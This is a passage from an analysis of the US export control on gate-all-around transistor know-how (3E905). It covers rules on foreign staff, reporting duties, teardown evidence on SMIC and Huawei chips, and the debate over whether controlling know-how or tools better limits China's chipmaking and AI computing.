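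### Foreign staff

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Releasing it abroad to an employee from a third country is a "deemed reexport". For 3E905, the relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer who was born in China and later took Canadian citizenship therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens and permanent residents need no authorisation.

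BIS exempted deemed exports of GAAFET know-how from the licence requirement, except to people from D:1 and D:5 countries. An Indian, Korean or Taiwanese engineer can therefore work on nanosheet recipes at a US plant without a licence, regardless of when they were hired. However, a company that can share a new recipe with a Taiwanese colleague in Arizona still needs a licence to email it to Taipei.

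A second general licence covers employees and contractors from D:1 and D:5 countries who already had their jobs on 6 September 2024. It extends to later versions of the technology, so they keep their access when the company improves a process. Without this licence, a company would have had to take Chinese engineers off GAAFET work the day the rule came out. BIS acknowledged that chipmakers and equipment makers struggle to hire and keep foreign experts. It also reasoned that companies have strong commercial motives to guard this know-how and already vet their staff, limit access and use non-disclosure agreements.

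For most of the other technology in the rule, BIS exempted existing staff. For GAAFETs, it instead chose a general licence with reporting duties because it wanted to know which foreign nationals were working on them.

A Chinese engineer whom a US chipmaker hired in 2023 and still employed on 6 September 2024 may go on working with GAAFET recipes, including new ones, as long as he or she is not on a US restricted-party list. The rule is less clear if the engineer moves to another US chipmaker in 2026, because it covers people "already employed by entities" on the cut-off date without specifying that the employer has to stay the same. The more natural reading is that the licence protects only the existing job, so a new employer would be wise to ask BIS first.

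The general licence doesn't cover a Chinese engineer whom the company first hires in 2026. The company needs an individual licence before it shows the engineer a controlled recipe. Because this deemed export counts as an export to China, the company should expect BIS to presume denial. The engineer can still do other work, such as chip design or the many process steps that 3E905 doesn't cover. The licence requirement ends if the engineer becomes a US permanent resident.

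In the same rule, BIS was more lenient on quantum computing. The general licence there has no cut-off date, so companies and universities can keep recruiting from China. BIS said that more than half of US degrees in the field go to temporary residents and that a licence requirement for these workers would be "devastating". The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly says that chip companies have more technical jobs than qualified Americans to fill them. BIS accepted that argument for chipmakers' existing staff but not for future hires.

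### Whether employment alone is enough

The association also asked whether a worker needed to have had access to the technology by 6 September 2024, or only to have been employed by then. For example, a company might want to give a GAAFET role to a Chinese engineer who was working on FinFETs at the time. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the exemptions for existing staff apply to people who "already have access", and that the GAAFET licence lets employees "continue access". Both phrases suggest that the FinFET engineer would not qualify, but the general licence itself mentions only employment.

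The legal text is a better guide than BIS's explanation, and the engineer qualifies under the text. BIS has had time to add a condition about access, but the wording in force in mid-2026 still covered only employment. A company that moves such an engineer without asking takes some risk, because BIS could cite its explanation as evidence of the licence's purpose.

### What companies have to report

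Companies that use either general licence must send BIS an annual report. The first was due on 5 November 2024 and covered 6 September to 28 October. Later reports cover the period to 31 December and are due by the following 1 February. Each report must describe the technology, name the parties to the collaboration with their addresses, and identify the final product if the company knows it. The reports do not cover transfers under License Exception IEC or an individual licence.

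A company also has 30 days to tell BIS when an employee from a D:1 or D:5 country leaves, whether by choice or not. It must give the names of the employee and the company, and report whether the employee is moving to another US employer or, if it knows, to a D:1 or D:5 country.

On the day the first reports were due, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS whether a company should file one report for partners and staff together, and whether it has to send a termination report for an employee who stays but becomes a US permanent resident. It also noted that the required contents suit partners much better than staff. For quantum technology, a company has to give the same personal details about each foreign worker as in a licence application. GAAFET reports don't require these details, so BIS may learn the name of a Chinese engineer on a GAAFET project only when that engineer leaves.

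## How to judge whether the control works

US officials hoped to slow China's AI computing by keeping a young technology out of its reach. To judge whether the GAAFET rule has done so, outsiders can at least partly check whether any Chinese factory makes GAAFET logic chips in volume, whether foreign know-how helped it, and whether the lack of GAAFETs limits China's AI computing. Up to late 2026, the most advanced Chinese chips that analysts had examined closely still used FinFETs, but it is much harder to show that the rule is the reason.

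### What Chinese factories make

The best evidence comes from taking chips apart. An analyst buys a phone, cuts a thin slice through its processor and photographs the slice with an electron microscope. Fins and nanosheets look different in cross-section, so a manufacturer can't hide which one it uses in a chip on public sale.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, examines the Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei phone processor with FinFET transistors. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes it on N+3, the most advanced process in China. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. That is 38 per cent fewer than the densest version of Intel's 18A, which uses GAAFETs.

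SMIC reached that density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their light has too long a wavelength to print the finest lines directly, so SMIC uses multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several rounds of processing. Each round adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* had identified the same process in December 2025 and judged it significantly less scaled than commercial 5 nm nodes. Two laboratories therefore agree on the process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the spacing of the fins, gates and wires and the full set of masks. But teardowns can only cover chips that are on sale, so they would miss a pilot line or a small batch made for the military.

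Huawei has since released a newer chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The company says it raised the density by stacking two layers of circuits, without relying on a finer manufacturing process, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown that found such a stack. These whole layers of circuits are unrelated to the stacked sheets inside a GAAFET. The cheapest phone in Huawei's October 2026 range still had the older Kirin 9030, according to Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026).

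Huawei's published plans also rely on stacking. Its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, counting every layer in the stack. STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip, and got 460 million for 2026. They also projected two next steps that SMIC could take without using EUV or replacing the fin. The first, using smaller cells and more multiple patterning, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm node. The second, moving power wiring and some contacts to the back of the chip, could match one version of Intel's 18A.

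### A working transistor and a production line

The Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already made GAAFETs in the laboratory, and in September 2026 news spread that it had now made them using only DUV machines. Olšan, in *Čína má tranzistory, které by konkurovaly 3nm a 2nm procesu*, gives on/off ratios of 760,000 and 970,000, so the devices are good switches that carry that many times more current when on than when off. But their dimensions are unknown, so a chip built from them might be no denser than a much older one. Olšan also notes that the institute seems to have made only individual transistors and no test chip.

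快科技's *DUV光刻机也能造3nm芯片！中科院GAA晶体管重大突破* (2026) explains that the design spaces the transistors further apart without losing performance, so DUV can make them. This makes only the transistors easier to produce, because the contacts and the first layer of wiring above them must be just as fine as before. Shilov (2026), in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, says a Chinese 3 nm node is years away.

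One good transistor is far from a product, because a chip needs billions of them. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so at N+3's density it could hold up to 16 billion transistors. Suppose one transistor in a billion fails, independently of the others. The average chip then has 16 dead transistors, and the chance that a chip has none is e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. If one in 100 billion fails, the chance rises to 85 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real chips have spare circuits that can replace some faulty ones, and real defects cluster. Still, measuring a few dozen transistors in a laboratory reveals almost nothing about failure rates this low.

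### Leaked secrets

China has no known GAAFET production line that foreign know-how could have helped, so for now the second check is whether secrets are leaking. The clearest case involving a GAAFET node is in Taiwan, where prosecutors in August 2025 charged three former TSMC employees with stealing secrets of the company's 2 nm process. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip machinery. The prosecutors alleged that the aim was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for 2 nm production.

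That is the kind of knowledge 3E905 describes, but the alleged recipient was a supplier from an allied country. The US rule also would not have applied unless TSMC's recipes had a link to the United States. Taiwan prosecuted under its own security law. 集微技术信息简报 (2025) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry proposed in November 2025 to add GAAFET processes to its export control list.

South Korea's best-known recent cases concern memory. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM process to the Chinese memory maker CXMT, and alleged that one of them had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. DRAM isn't GAAFET logic, so the case isn't direct evidence about 3E905. But it shows what a determined competitor looks for, and why a licence requirement is weak protection against theft. Someone willing to break Korean law won't apply to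 Washington for a licence. The rule can stop legal transfers, such as those made through a joint project, a consulting contract or a subsidiary.

### What is holding China back

The absence of a Chinese GAAFET doesn't by itself show that the rule works, because China also lacks other equipment for making advanced chips. Export restrictions stop the Dutch company ASML from selling EUV machines there, and China has limited access to other advanced tools. If SMIC can't print the fine contacts and wires of a 3 nm chip, it can't make one, even if it knows how to release nanosheets.

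Debates about the rule often overlook the controls that came before it. The separate licence rule for supplying advanced Chinese chip factories is older than 3E905, and SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020. A US company that wanted to send SMIC a nanosheet recipe in 2023 therefore already needed permission, and would probably not have got it. 3E905 mostly added a check on transfers to other countries, from which the know-how might later reach China, and on Chinese staff in the United States. Its own effect must therefore be smaller than that of all the US controls together.

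Still, the transistor and the lithography are partly separate problems. Tom's Hardware's *White House seeks to restrict China’s access to GAA chip technology* argued in 2024 that SMIC could in theory add GAAFETs to its existing 7 nm process and gain some power and performance. It based this partly on the claim that GAAFETs need only single patterning. A reader objected that SMIC's 7 nm FinFETs already need multiple patterning, which seems right. But a GAAFET with relaxed spacing still doesn't require EUV, because the thinness of a nanosheet comes from growing a thin layer of silicon, not from printing a narrow line. The Chinese laboratory device supports this.

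SMIC has not sold a gate-all-around chip. It may lack the know-how, or it may have decided that denser wiring and stacked circuits give a better return for the effort. Teardowns of FinFET chips can't show which explanation is right, but other evidence could.

| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A Chinese pilot line prints the patterns well but loses most wafers when it releases the sheets | Missing know-how is the main obstacle |
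| SMIC gains a working substitute for EUV and still sells only FinFETs several years later | Missing know-how is probably an obstacle |
| SMIC makes good GAAFETs at relaxed spacing but can't shrink the contacts and wires | Missing tools are the main obstacle |
| BIS publishes how many 3E905 applications it refused, and for which recipients | How much legal transfer the rule itself blocked |
| Investigators trace a Chinese GAAFET recipe to a foreign company | The control, or a partner's version of it, leaked |

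Companies that can buy tools freely offer another comparison. Samsung and Intel have access to EUV machines but have still struggled with yield, so tools alone are not enough. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up founded in 2022, has had both EUV machines and IBM's help with nanosheets. It announced working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. If a newcomer with these advantages needs about five years, a Chinese company that began serious work in 2024 would have had nothing to sell by 2026 even without the rule.

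The missing tools probably explain more of the gap so far than the know-how rule, 3E905, does. N+3 gives some support for this because it shows the effects of the equipment controls. STEEL Team and colleagues found quadruple patterning in its finest wiring, where N6 appeared to need only double patterning. They describe the two processes as comparable nodes, one under heavy export controls and the other free of them. No such pair of chips exists for testing the effect of 3E905. The rule could matter more later if China solves its lithography problem and nanosheets become its next obstacle.

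### What the missing transistor costs in AI computing

By December 2026, GAAFETs were only beginning to reach AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. AMD's MI450X is the main example. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, it has a top die on TSMC's N2, which uses GAAFETs, and a base die on N3P, which uses FinFETs. Nvidia chose TSMC's 3 nm FinFET technology for Rubin, its 2026 accelerator generation. TSMC designed its A16 node for AI and other heavy computing, but planned to start volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), so accelerators made on it will come later.

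China's present disadvantage in AI chips therefore has little to do with GAAFETs. The efficiency gap appears even between FinFET chips. According to figures from the same teardown, the main core of Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip made on TSMC's 5 nm FinFET process, is 57 per cent faster than the Kirin 9030's at about the same power, 4.5 watts. Part of that lead comes from Apple's better core design.

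As more accelerators move to GAAFET nodes, the transistor will begin to affect how much computing a fixed power supply can support. If a new node cuts the energy needed for each operation by 30 per cent, the same supply can run 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many operations per second. For A16 the gain could be larger. TSMC says that N2P uses 36 per cent less power than N3E, and that A16 uses a further 15 to 20 per cent less. If these savings multiply, A16 would need between 51 and 54 per cent of the power N3E does, and the same supply could run roughly 1.8 to 1.95 times as many operations.

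These sums leave out memory, networking and cooling. If those take 40 per cent of the power and the logic chips take the other 60, a 30 per cent saving on the logic alone cuts total power to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82 of its original level. The gain then shrinks from 1.43 to 1.22.

The calculation also assumes that there are enough chips to use all the power. If a company has electricity for 15,000 accelerators but can obtain only 10,000, better efficiency does not let it run more accelerators, though each one might run faster. How many it can obtain depends on the factory's yield, the supply of fast memory and the capacity for packaging, which joins the memory to the logic. China's problem now looks more like a shortage of good chips than of electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system, links 384 Ascend accelerators to compensate for the weaker performance of each one, but uses more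 power as a result.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, in which case the transistors available at home matter less. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026 with a new rule (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The better that rule works, the more China's AI developers will depend on what SMIC can make.

### The argument over next-node controls

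Supporters of early control want to act while few people hold the knowledge. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, made the general case in September 2022, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary when BIS wrote the GAAFET rule, repeatedly promised to add controls as needed to keep the most advanced AI technology from Beijing, according to the Bloomberg story that AJOT reprinted. Early control interrupts fewer sales and projects, and BIS's general licences reduced the disruption further by allowing work that had already begun to continue.

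The GAAFET rule may also last longer than a control on a single node. Researchers are already building the nanosheet transistor's likely successor, a design that stacks one transistor on top of another. One version in the VLSI Symposium tipsheet has gate-all-around channels in both layers. These channels are still flat sheets, so 3E905 would probably cover the know-how for making that version.

The strongest counterargument is that the lead may not be at risk in the way the rule assumes. If China can't use the know-how for years because it lacks the tools, a licence requirement protects little in the meantime, while companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have to do the paperwork from the first day. But know-how can't be taken back once it has spread, so a control that seems to do little now could prove worthwhile later, provided that the paperwork stays light.

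Others would focus export controls on machines. In October 2026 Bits&Chips covered a report calling for a blanket ban on exports to China of immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses in place of EUV. Governments can track machines far more easily than files or conversations, because machines are large, few companies make them, and they need spare parts and servicing for years. Huawei has more or less conceded that equipment matters. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that Zhang Ping'an, who runs its cloud business, did not expect China to get the equipment for 3.5 nm or smaller chips soon. The case for focusing on machines is stronger on the evidence so far.

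Controls on tools have limits. The EUV restrictions did not stop SMIC from reaching the density of TSMC's N6 process, and a tool ban now would leave SMIC with the DUV machines it already owns. As tools become scarcer, knowing how to get more out of old ones becomes more valuable, which is a reason to control both tools and know-how. BIS did this in 2024, when it controlled etching machines along with the know-how.

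A third group thinks that controls of either kind speed up Chinese self-reliance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which had lost sales to the controls on AI chips, called those controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. STEEL Team and colleagues report that losing access to US design software forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to build their own. They add that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction, which will make sanctions on SMIC alone less effective. Chu, writing in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who see Huawei's new phones as progress in overcoming US controls.

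But China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the GAAFET rule, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for it. Faster effort also doesn't mean that China is catching up. STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that China is still advancing but is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) reports that Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, acknowledged shortly before the October 2026 launch that the company still faces constraints. The objection also applies less to a control on know-how than to a ban on products. When the United States bars the sale of a machine or an AI chip, the customers turn to Chinese suppliers. Few Chinese companies were buying GAAFET recipes in 2024, so 3E905 brought Chinese suppliers hardly any new business.

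The Chinese government rejects the premise of the controls. When the United States tightened its chip rules again in December 2024, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and threatening the stability of global supply chains. GAAFET chips do have military uses, and China restricts exports of its own, including rare earths. But the United States has given the complaint some substance. In 2025 it placed broad restrictions on chip design software for China, then lifted them less than two months later in a trade deal tied to rare earths. Trading away one control will make it harder to persuade other countries that the next one is purely about security, and the GAAFET rule depends on partners adopting the same control.
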